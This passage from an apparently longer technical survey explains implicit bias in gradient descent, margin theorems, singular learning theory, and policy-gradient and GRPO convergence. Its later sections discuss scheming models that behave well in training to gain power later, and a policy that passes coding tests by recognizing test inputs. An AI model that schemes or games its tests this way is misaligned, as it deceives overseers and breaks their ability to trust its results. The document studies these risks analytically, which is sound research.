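With several examples the gradient is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so w is always such a sum too. Let w* be the fitting solution that training reaches and v any other. Both make the same prediction on every training input, so v − w* is perpendicular to all those inputs and hence to w*. By Pythagoras' theorem,

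‖v‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖v − w*‖²

so w* is the shortest solution that fits. This is the minimum-norm solution that Bartlett and colleagues studied in their work on benign overfitting.

The result depends on the starting point. Gradient descent starting at (4, −2), which is perpendicular to (1, 2), ends at (5, 0), because training adds (1, 2) and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. In general, it ends at the fitting solution nearest its starting point. A very wide network with a fixed tangent kernel is nearly linear in its parameters, so the same argument applies approximately.

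The result also depends on the optimizer. Sign descent moves every parameter by the same amount, as Adam would without its running averages. Coordinate descent moves only the parameter with the largest gradient. With very small steps from zero, the three methods give different answers on the same example:

| Method | Solution | Quantity it minimizes | Prediction for (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | Length | 0 |
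| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | Largest absolute weight | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | Sum of absolute weights | −2.5 |

### The widest margin

Classifiers are usually trained with a log-probability loss, which has no minimum when a linear classifier can separate the classes. For a linear classifier with weights w, the loss on an example x with label y = ±1 is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)). Once every example is on the correct side, lengthening w always lowers the loss, so w grows without bound during training. The predicted class depends only on w's direction.

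Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction that is. Let ŵ be the shortest vector with y ŵ·x ≥ 1 on every training example. Its direction maximizes the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder that grows at most as fast as ln ln t

The theorem holds from any starting point if the data are linearly separable, the loss is smooth with an exponential tail, and the learning rate is below the usual stability limit.

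The exponential tail of the loss explains the result. An example with a score of 10 contributes about e^(−10) times its input to the gradient, and one with a score of 20 contributes about e^(−20) times its input, a factor 22,000 times smaller. As w grows, the gradient comes almost entirely from the examples nearest the boundary. The direction of w therefore becomes a combination of those examples alone, with positive coefficients, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin solution. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) shows that the result fails for losses with heavy enough tails.

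The direction converges extremely slowly. Its error falls only as 1/ln t, while the loss falls as 1/t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls a thousandfold but the error in direction only halves, and halving it again takes until step 10¹². Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why a classifier can keep improving on new examples long after its training loss is tiny. According to Nacson and colleagues, increasing the learning rate to compensate for the vanishing gradient speeds up convergence to about ln t/√t. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that large constant learning rates lead to the same limit, at the same 1/ln t rate, at the edge of stability.

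A wide margin helps with new examples because a short weight vector then fits the data. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard bounds limit the population error in this case. For inputs of length at most 1, these bounds are roughly proportional to 1/(γ√n), where γ is the margin and n is the number of examples. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples give a bound of 0.1 when the margin is 0.1, but a bound of 10 when the margin is 0.001, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

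### Margins in deep networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to networks in which multiplying all parameters by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with the power equal to their depth D. The theorem assumes an exponential-type loss and that training reaches 100% accuracy on the training set at some point. It covers gradient flow for ReLU networks, and both gradient flow and gradient descent with small steps for smooth networks.

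The normalized margin is the smallest score y h(x; w) in the training set divided by ‖w‖^D. Lyu and Li prove that a smoothed version of this margin never decreases after that point. The parameters grow without limit, and any direction they converge to satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing ‖w‖ subject to y h(x; w) ≥ 1 on every example. Such a direction is called a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point.

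A KKT point always has the widest margin for a linear classifier, but it may not for a deep network, just as a point with zero gradient may not have the lowest loss. Suppose the model is h(x) = a³x₁ + b³x₂ and the only training input is (1, 2), with label 1. If gradient flow starts at a = 1 and b = 0.1, a grows forever but b never exceeds 0.125. The parameters approach the direction (1, 0), whose normalized margin is 1. If it starts at a = 0.1 and b = 1, they approach (0, 1), whose normalized margin is 2. On the new input (−1, 2), the first run eventually predicts −1 and the second predicts 1. Both runs satisfy the theorem, so it doesn't determine which class the trained model will assign.

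Deeper networks approach the limit even more slowly, because the length of w grows as (ln t)^(1/D). With ten layers, going from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000 lengthens w by only about 7%. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST at a constant learning rate, its normalized margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell increased the margin to about 0.0012, and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Longer training also made the network more robust to small changes in its inputs.

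Many practical networks lack the scaling property because they have bias terms, residual connections or activation functions such as GELU. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to networks that nearly have the property when their parameters are large. The extension applies only once training has reached a loss that is small compared with the network's departure from exact scaling, which is a stricter condition than classifying every example correctly.

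### The margin that Adam maximizes

Developers of language models mostly use Adam or Muon. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that Adam moves towards KKT points of a margin-maximization problem that measures w by its largest absolute entry instead of its length. Muon's problem uses the largest singular value across all the weight matrices.

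The difference can change a prediction. If the only training input is (1, 2) with label 1, gradient descent moves a linear classifier towards the direction (1, 2) and Adam moves it towards (1, 1). For the new input (3, −2), the scores are −1 and 1, so the two classifiers predict different labels.

Gronich and Vardi study continuous-time training with a decaying learning rate and a smooth network, which rules out plain ReLU. They also assume that the direction of w converges and keeps a positive margin. They leave out Adam's stability constant, a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An earlier proof included the constant and showed that a version of Adam maximizes the ordinary margin, because the gradients shrink until the constant dominates. In practice the constant is usually negligible throughout training, so leaving it out is more realistic. But if such a small number can change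 the limit, the limit is probably a poor guide to a network after an ordinary amount of training.

None of these margin theorems applies directly to language-model pretraining, which can't fit its data exactly. Training a reward model repeatedly on a fixed set of human comparisons comes closer to meeting the theorems' assumptions.

### A preference for simple functions

A more general hypothesis is that trained networks tend to compute simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested it on functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible lists of seven bits. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the lists until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training half, and a learner that picks one uniformly at random does no better than guessing on the test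 half. The trained networks did far better than guessing when the target function was simple.

Mingard and colleagues traced this to the networks' random starting parameters. They sampled 100 million random parameter settings and recorded which function the network computed with each. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity, measured by how hard its list of outputs is to compress. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. These two effects nearly cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

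Using tanh units and random weights eight times larger weakened the preference for simple functions. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than average, but this wasn't enough to offset the huge number of complex ones, and the networks generalized much worse on simple targets. This is good evidence that the preference helps cause generalization, at least on these small problems.

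Not all networks have this preference. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) examined untrained networks with random weights and found that ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight scale tested. With tanh or sine units, greater depth or larger weights made the functions much more complex. Residual connections and layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range, favoured simplicity. Multiplying internal values together, as attention does, had the opposite effect.

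A bias toward simple functions doesn't always help either. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes a search for activation functions suited to particular tasks. For images, the best ones were almost identical to ReLU and GELU. Activation functions that favoured more complexity worked better for tabular data, regression and some algorithmic tasks, and in cases of shortcut learning, where a network relies on an easy feature that matches the labels in training. If a grader's approval depends partly on how an answer looks, a preference for simple functions could favour that shortcut over the target.

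All of this depends on what "simple" means. Teney and colleagues used three measures: how rapidly a function varies, the degree of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well its outputs compress. The measures mostly agreed on their random networks, but they can disagree. A function with a short description can also be hard to learn. For example, a parity of ten inputs out of 100 can be specified in about 44 bits, but it is a polynomial of degree ten, and gradient descent can hardly detect it. The ideal measure of description length, Kolmogorov complexity, is impossible to compute in general and depends on the programming language.

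### Flat minima

Another hypothesis is that training tends to reach flat minima, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and that networks at such minima generalize better. The PAC-Bayes bounds of the previous section give some support, since they are tighter for networks whose loss rises little when noise is added to their parameters. Large learning rates also limit sharpness, as the edge-of-stability results showed. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2016) found in experiments that large minibatches led to sharper minima and worse results on new examples than small ones did.

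However, networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. For the two-parameter loss (ab − 1)², sharpness grows without limit along the curve ab = 1, although the network computes the same function at every point there. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised this objection for ReLU networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*. Flatness may still accompany good generalization among networks trained in similar ways, but it can't fully explain why they generalize.

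### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces sharpness with a measure that doesn't vary along the curve ab = 1. It describes a Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings instead of following one path. After n examples, the probability of a setting w is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nF(w)), where F is the average log-probability loss.

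For small ε, the volume of parameter settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value there is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. For the loss w², λ is ½, and the settings within ε = 0.0001 lie less than 0.01 from zero. For w⁴, λ is ¼, and they lie less than 0.1 from zero. A parameter that has no effect adds nothing to λ. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) points out that this is true of the outgoing weights of a ReLU unit that never activates, which can take any value. For (ab − 1)², λ is ½ everywhere on the curve ab = 1.

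Only settings whose excess loss is below about 1/n keep much of their probability, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The free energy of the region, which is the negative logarithm of its unnormalized probability, is therefore approximately

nF + λ ln n

and the learner favours the region where this is lowest.

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 higher than another's but a coefficient 5 lower. At n = 10,000, the higher loss counts 10 against it and the lower coefficient counts 5 ln n, about 46, in its favor, so this simpler solution is more probable. At n = 100,000, those amounts are 100 and about 58, so the more accurate solution is more probable. The switch happens abruptly near 54,500 examples. Ignoring smaller terms in the formula, the odds are about 60 to 1 for the simpler solution at 50,000 examples and about 150 to 1 against it at 60,000.

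*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Suppose the intended behaviour is complex and has the lowest loss, but a simpler, misaligned behaviour does almost as well. A Bayesian learner with too few examples would prefer the misaligned behaviour even though the training data specify the intended one perfectly.

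Rare situations make this worse. If the two behaviours differ by a loss of 1 on one example in a million, the average difference is 0.000001. Over 100,000 fine-tuning examples this adds up to 0.1, which a difference in λ of 0.01 would outweigh. Large datasets help far less with rare situations, where mistakes may do the most harm, than with common ones.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hope to use the geometry of the loss to find out what a network has learned and to choose data that teach it the right thing. For the first purpose, Hoogland describes a tool called a susceptibility, which estimates how some property of a model would change if the training data shifted slightly. In one language model, susceptibilities separated the attention heads that continue repeated patterns from the other heads. For large shifts, Hoogland suggests calculating further terms of the same expansion, but it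 is not known whether a few terms would be enough. A small change could have a large effect in, for example, a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

One objection is that developers don't train networks by Bayesian sampling. In the opening example, a Bayesian learner would spread its probability along the whole line of solutions, but gradient descent from (4, −2) goes to (5, 0) every time. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that gradient descent need not find the most probable parameters. Hoogland calls the Bayesian learner an idealized model whose predictions need testing on real networks.

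They rely on evidence that gradient descent and Bayesian learning often behave alike. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Carroll and others, in which small transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. Training first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to one that memorized the training tasks and had a higher λ. A Bayesian learner would make the same switch as n grew. Mingard and colleagues offer more direct support. In their seven-bit experiments, stochastic gradient descent found functions with roughly the probabilities that Bayesian sampling predicts, and they cite similar results for many datasets and architectures.

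The transformer experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because gradient descent can produce the same sequence for other reasons. In Saxe and colleagues' deep linear network, training learns strong modes before weak ones because they grow faster, without any sampling. Training for more steps also differs from training on more data. Mingard and colleagues' comparison is more convincing, but rough agreement about common functions is little evidence about the rare ones, which a safety argument would need to cover.

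### Counting arguments about scheming

The same issues come up in a dispute about whether training is likely to produce schemers, meaning models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith (2023) sets out a counting argument for this in *Scheming AIs*:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training serves them all.
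3. So more of the models that earn a high reward are schemers.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably select a schemer.

Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which the many ways to be a schemer justify taking scheming seriously unless there is some reason training would avoid it. He estimates a probability of about 25% that a goal-directed model sophisticated enough to scheme, and trained with ordinary methods, would be a schemer.

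Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reply in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Far more functions fit the training set and go wrong on new inputs than fit it and stay right. By that reasoning, training should select a function that goes wrong, but it usually doesn't.

The theorems give only limited support to the premise about specific goals, because they confirm that many solutions can fit the same data but not that those solutions include models with goals. The premise about schemers also requires the model to know that it is in training, plan far ahead, and be right that good behaviour will protect its goal. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a goal is a separate part of a network that could be swapped while everything else stayed the same. No theorem about margins or free energy bears on that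 doubt or on the requirements for scheming.

The meaning of "more" in the third step depends on how solutions are counted. If every function counts equally, Belrose and Pope are right that the fourth step doesn't follow, and Mingard and colleagues' uniform learner, which weights functions this way, only guesses. But someone who accepts the counting argument can count parameter settings instead. Mingard and colleagues did this with random networks, and it predicted good generalization on simple targets. Belrose and Pope's reply therefore defeats the version of the argument that counts functions, but leaves open the version that compares volumes of parameter space. That version would need the relative volumes of scheming and non-scheming solutions in a large model, which nobody has measured.

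Simplicity arguments have the same gap. A schemer's goal might be simpler than the intended one, but a schemer also has to work out that it should behave well, and Carlsmith notes that this extra reasoning could hurt its performance. Suppose the simpler goal removes 20 bits from the description and the extra reasoning adds 30. A preference proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the description length in bits, would then favour the non-schemer by about 1,000 to 1. If the reasoning added only 10 bits, it would favour the schemer by the same factor. Without a way to measure those bits in a real network, the argument could support either conclusion. The looser version, without bit counts, avoids false precision, but its probability has to come from judgement.

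A count of possible goals also leaves out the starting point, which decided the outcome in several of the examples above. In post-training, the starting point is a pretrained model. In the linear case, gradient descent changes only the part of the weights that affects the outputs on the training inputs, so the part of (4, −2) that had no effect on the training example did not change. If a pretrained model already had a tendency that never affected its score, post-training might leave it in place for the same reason. If it had no such tendency, the large number of possible schemers would not by itself cause training to move the model towards one. Real post-training is not linear, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that testing the model before post-training could be more informative than counting possible goals. A later section covers experiments on which goals networks learn.

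## Gradient ascent on a reward signal

In reinforcement learning, gradient ascent can train a policy on rewards that can't be differentiated, such as human verdicts or unit test results, because it differentiates the policy's probabilities instead. For policies stored as tables, it provably reaches the highest possible reward, but the proofs don't extend to deep networks. Even for tables, training can be extremely slow when the policy rarely produces good outputs, because the policy generates its own training examples.

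### The policy gradient

Let π(y) be the probability that a policy with parameters w gives to output y for some prompt, and let r(y) be the reward for that output. The expected reward is

J(w) = Σ π(y) r(y)

with one term for every possible output. Only the probabilities depend on w, so the gradient is Σ r(y)∇π(y). This sum has far too many terms to compute. But ∇π(y) equals π(y)∇ln π(y), which turns the sum into an average over the policy's own outputs:

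∇J(w) = E[r(y) ∇ln π(y)]

A few sampled outputs therefore give an estimate of the gradient that is right on average. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) use this derivation to explain REINFORCE, Williams's 1992 algorithm. They point out that ∇ln π(y) is the step supervised learning would take if y were the correct label. With rewards of 1 and 0, the policy trains on its own successful outputs.

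The update depends on the reward only through the numerical score given to each sampled output. Two checkers that give the sampled outputs the same scores produce identical updates, even if their code differs and they disagree about every other output.

A long answer also gets only one reward. The answer's log-probability is a sum over tokens, and the reward multiplies every term equally, so a correct final answer reinforces a faulty intermediate step as much as the correct ones. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, consider this the main limitation for multi-step reasoning.

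Practitioners usually subtract a baseline from the reward. Subtracting a constant can greatly reduce the noise in the updates without changing their average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so the average of ∇ln π(y) is zero. For example, if all rewards lie between 10 and 11, subtracting 10.5 removes a large push that every sampled output would otherwise get.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

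Developers often add a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model π_ref, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

J(w) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The divergence is the same one as in the PAC-Bayes bounds, and β now sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = π*.

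Suppose one output earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, and the reference model gives that output a probability of one in a million. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, which raises its probability to 2.2%. With β = 0.05, the probability is 99.8%. An output the reference model never produces keeps probability zero for any β, so *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) assumes a reference policy that gives every output some probability. Language models formally meet this assumption, but some of the probabilities can be tiny.

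### A push proportional to p(1 − p)

The formula for π* describes the best policy without showing that gradient ascent finds it. The simplest case has two outputs, each with its own parameter, called a logit, and no penalty. The first output has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the difference between the logits. The gradient for the first output's logit is

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

and the second logit gets the same push in the opposite direction.

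If the first output earns 1 and the second earns 0, the push is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.000001 when p is one in a million. Under gradient flow, raising p to 50% takes about 6.6 units of time from 10%, but about 500,000 from one in a million. The factor 1 − p slows the end of training. Raising p from 50% to 99% takes about 54 units, and from 50% to 99.9% about 506, so cutting the remaining error tenfold takes roughly ten times as long.

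### Convergence for tabular policies

A tabular policy has a separate logit for every output or, in a task with many steps, for every action in every state. Even then, the expected reward isn't a concave function of the logits, and a policy that always picks the best action needs infinitely large logits. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) nevertheless proves that gradient ascent converges to the best possible expected reward. The theorem assumes exact gradients, a small enough learning rate, and training that starts in every state with positive probability, and it gives no rate of convergence.

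Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, supplied one. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1 and a unique best output a*, they show that

‖∇J‖ ≥ π(a*) (r(a*) − J)

This resembles the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition for wide networks, but its constant shrinks with the probability of the best output. Together with the descent lemma, it implies that after t steps the expected reward is within 5/(c²t) of the best, where c is the lowest probability of a* during training. If K outputs start equally likely, the bound is 5K²/t. With ten outputs, 50,000 steps are enough to come within 0.01. With the 65 billion two-token answers in the first section, the bound guarantees this accuracy only after about 2 × 10²⁴ steps.

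From other starting points, c can be lower than the initial probability of a*. Suppose three outputs have rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and probabilities 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20. The expected reward is 0.745, so the first two outputs are both better than average, but the gradient for the second one's logit is nine times larger because that output is more common. The best output's probability therefore falls, even though the gradient is exact. It recovers only later, when its advantage over the typical output is about 0.1.

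Mei and colleagues also proved that plain gradient ascent can't converge faster than the 1/t rate. Adding a bonus for randomness, called entropy regularization, makes convergence exponentially fast. This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, so training converges to the policy that maximizes the penalized objective instead of the one with the highest reward.

### A task that takes exponential time

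The hidden constant can be enormous. In tasks with many steps, theorists usually multiply a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, with γ slightly below 1, so that about 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed tasks with at most three actions per state. Training has exact gradients, starts in a uniformly chosen state, and begins with all actions equally likely. Even so, bringing the average shortfall below 0.07 takes a number of steps at least proportional to

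S^(2^(C/(1−γ)))

where S is the number of states and C is a positive constant.

The main states form a chain. Learning the right action in a state takes at least roughly the time needed two states earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if the first state takes 1,000 steps, the third takes at least about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) gives the same intuition as for the two-output case, that ascent stalls when the best action's probability is close to zero.

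Natural policy gradient avoids this by rescaling the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy. In the two-output case, this cancels the factor p(1 − p), so raising p from one in a million to 50% takes about 14 units of time. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, the method comes within ε of the best value in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, however many states there are. But the exact method has to invert a matrix with a row and column for every parameter, which is infeasible for a language model.

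### What changes with a deep network

A network's outputs share parameters, so raising one output's probability also changes others. The conclusion of the convergence theorem can fail even for a policy with one parameter. Let outputs A, B and C have logits w, 0 and −w and rewards 1, 0 and 0.9. Large positive values of w make A nearly certain. But gradient ascent from w = −1 moves w towards minus infinity, so C becomes nearly certain and the expected reward approaches 0.9. A tabular policy with the same starting probabilities would converge to A.

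The features in this example order the outputs A, B, C, while the rewards order them A, C, B. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) studies conditions on such orderings for policies with linear features. It describes global convergence of ordinary softmax policy gradient as an unsolved problem even when the features can represent the rewards exactly. A network may also be unable to represent the optimal policy. Agarwal and colleagues note that training can then do no better than the best policy the network can represent.

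For a general network, only the guarantee of a small gradient from the section on stationary points remains, and it is particularly weak here. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of H steps with a reward only at the end. At each step, one of four actions leads onward. They use the action probabilities as parameters. If the policy gives the right action a probability below ¼ everywhere, the gradient's length is at most 3^(−H/4) once H is large enough. For H = 600 this is below 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy is far from optimal. In longer chains many higher derivatives are just as small, so results about escaping saddle points don't help. Algorithms designed to explore unfamiliar states solve the same chain efficiently, so the difficulty comes from following the gradient.

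### Groups of answers

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used method for reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. It samples a group of G answers to each prompt and replaces each reward with an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If only one answer in a group of eight is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update, apart from any KL penalty. This happens 92% of the time when the success probability is 99%. When the success probability is one in a million, it takes about 125,000 groups on average to find one with a correct answer. Mishra and colleagues prove that such sparsity worsens during training.

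Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective. Davis and Recht show that with very large groups and rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of the success probability p. In the two-output case, the gradient becomes √(p(1 − p)), which is a thousand times larger than REINFORCE's when p is one in a million. With groups of eight answers, the expected gradient is only about 2.6 times larger, because a rare success still has to appear in the sample.

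With several prompts, the new objective changes how much weight each one gets. A prompt with a success probability of 1% gets five times the weight of one at 50%. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this to maximizing p, and note that both objectives have the same optimum if the policy can learn to answer every prompt. They also stress that no version of the algorithm can make progress if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

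The policy gradient also favors likely answers over rare ones that earn the same reward. If two correct answers have probabilities of 20% and 2% and everything else is wrong, it raises the first answer's logit ten times as fast, so the gap between them widens. *CoRPO* (2025) cites evidence of this in GRPO, where training reinforces answers that are already likely, neglects rare ones, and concentrates on a narrow set of solutions.

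### What the GRPO theorems assume

Implementations often take several gradient steps on the same batch, so the answers come from an older policy, π_old. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) gives the full objective, which multiplies each advantage by the ratio π/π_old and clips the ratio to a narrow band. If the band's upper limit is 1.2, a correct answer stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%.

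Most theoretical work leaves out clipping. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), which studies thresholds for the learning rate, drops it to simplify the analysis. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the policy stays close to π_old and considers only groups with both right and wrong answers. Under those conditions, the expected GRPO update for a prompt is a positive multiple of the true gradient, so it points in the same direction. But the result excludes groups that produce no update, which are the main obstacle on hard prompts.

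Most of the convergence results also require fresh samples from the current policy. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) proves that the average squared gradient norm falls as 1/√T for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This is the usual rate for noisy gradients, and the reward may still be low. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that GRPO converges faster than REINFORCE when prompts differ enough in the variance of their rewards, but only with fresh samples and policies that are linear in fixed features.

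*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves the strongest result, a bound on the distance from the best achievable reward. It also shows that the group mean is nearly as good a baseline as the policy's exact expected reward, with an extra error that shrinks as 1/G². The main theorems leave out the standard deviation, the reuse of old samples and the KL penalty, but a supplement extends some of the results to all three.

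The more serious restriction is Zhou and colleagues' assumption about exploration, which requires the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition to hold with one constant μ > 0 for all parameters. The two-output policy violates this because, with a reward difference of 1, μ can be at most 2p²(1 − p), which goes to zero with p. If the parameters are bounded so that p never falls below one in a million, μ is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹². The assumption therefore rules out the case in which the policy hardly ever produces the right answer, or allows it only with a uselessly small constant.

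*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats each round of GRPO with a KL penalty as a map from one success probability to the next. The success probability at which the sequence settles is higher than the reference model's. The paper proves that the sequence converges from nearby starting points if the penalty is strong enough. For a final success probability of 90%, a penalty coefficient β above about 1.3 is enough.

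### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that it ranks correctly. But *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that the speed of training depends on the variance of the reward over the policy's own outputs. If the policy chooses between two outputs with rewards r₁ and r₂, and picks the first with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)². Both the variance and the gradient vanish as p approaches 0 or 1, or as the two rewards become equal.

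Suppose a policy outputs A and B with probability about 50% each and C with probability one in a million, and their true rewards are 0, 0.9 and 1. One reward model scores them 0, 0.001 and 1, which ranks every pair correctly. A second scores them 0, 1 and 0, which ranks only one of the three pairs correctly. The gradient on B's logit is a thousand times larger under the second model, so training on it quickly raises the true reward from 0.45 towards 0.9, while training on the first model barely changes the policy.

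Razin and colleagues prove that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. A variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound holds because when V is small, higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly. It applies to language models of any architecture, but it assumes gradient flow with exact gradients. The theorem that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than with a very inaccurate one covers only tabular policies.

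Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a separate high-quality reward model as the true reward. They rescaled all the reward models to a common range. One had an accuracy of 66% on the policy's outputs and a variance of 0.63. Another had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, because they had squeezed its scores together. Training on the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly. Across the reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts, while accuracy on the policy's outputs correlated at −0.28. These figures come from a handful of models, one of them designed to demonstrate the effect, so the ranking of speeds is more convincing than the exact correlations.

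For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model beat training on the true reward, which had a variance of only 0.26. The advantage disappeared with longer training, for reasons covered in the next section. The best reward model also depended on the policy, since a model that separates one policy's likely outputs may give nearly equal scores to another policy's likely outputs. A benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to a policy can't detect this dependence.

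### Data that depend on the policy

The policy produces its own training data, so the data distribution changes at every step. Stochastic gradient ascent can still work if the policy samples fresh outputs at each step, because those outputs are independent given the current parameters and the gradient estimate is still correct on average. Ghadimi and Lan's theorem allows for such data.

Reusing old outputs is harder to justify. Weighting each one by π/π_old corrects the average, but the weights can become extreme. If the new policy makes each of an answer's 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the weight for the whole answer is about 21,000. Clipping limits the weights but makes the average wrong again. Even with fresh samples, if a chance error lowers a good output's probability, that output is sampled less often, which leaves less data to correct the error.

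As with the safety judges, a guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality no longer holds once the policy changes. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives 1 to one in a thousand of the starting policy's outputs and correctly gives 0.5 to the rest. A test on the starting policy's outputs would find an error rate of about 0.1%. But the optimal policy with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 produces the overrated outputs 13% of the time. The 2026 bound for verifiable rewards avoids this problem because its data are the prompts and the sampling noise, which don't depend on the policy.

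When an agent acts over many steps, its policy also determines which states it encounters. For gradient ascent directly on the action probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the number of gradient steps grows with the square of a mismatch coefficient. The coefficient is the largest ratio, over all states, of the share of time an optimal policy spends in a state to the probability that training starts there. If an optimal policy spends 10% of its time in a state where one training run in 10,000 starts, the coefficient is at least 1,000, which multiplies the bound by at least a million.

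### What the policy converges to

In all of these theorems, r is whatever reward the training code computes, and convergence means a high value of that reward, including any penalty and normalization. Suppose a policy can solve a programming task honestly and pass 90% of the tests, or write a program that recognizes the test inputs and pass them all. If the reward is the share of tests passed, Agarwal and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a tabular policy will converge to writing the program that recognizes the test inputs. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 would limit the change, but the optimal policy's odds of writing the dishonest program would still be 2.7 times the reference model's.

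## What optimising a proxy does to the target

The theorems about policy gradients concern the proxy, the score that the training code computes. They don't establish the third claim in the first section, that a good score also serves the target. That claim can fail even if the proxy is accurate on every output developers have checked, because training moves the policy towards outputs with high scores, and some of those scores are high by mistake.

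### Rewards from comparisons

Reward models learn from judgements of which of two answers to a prompt is better. The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also use. It assumes that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

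P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

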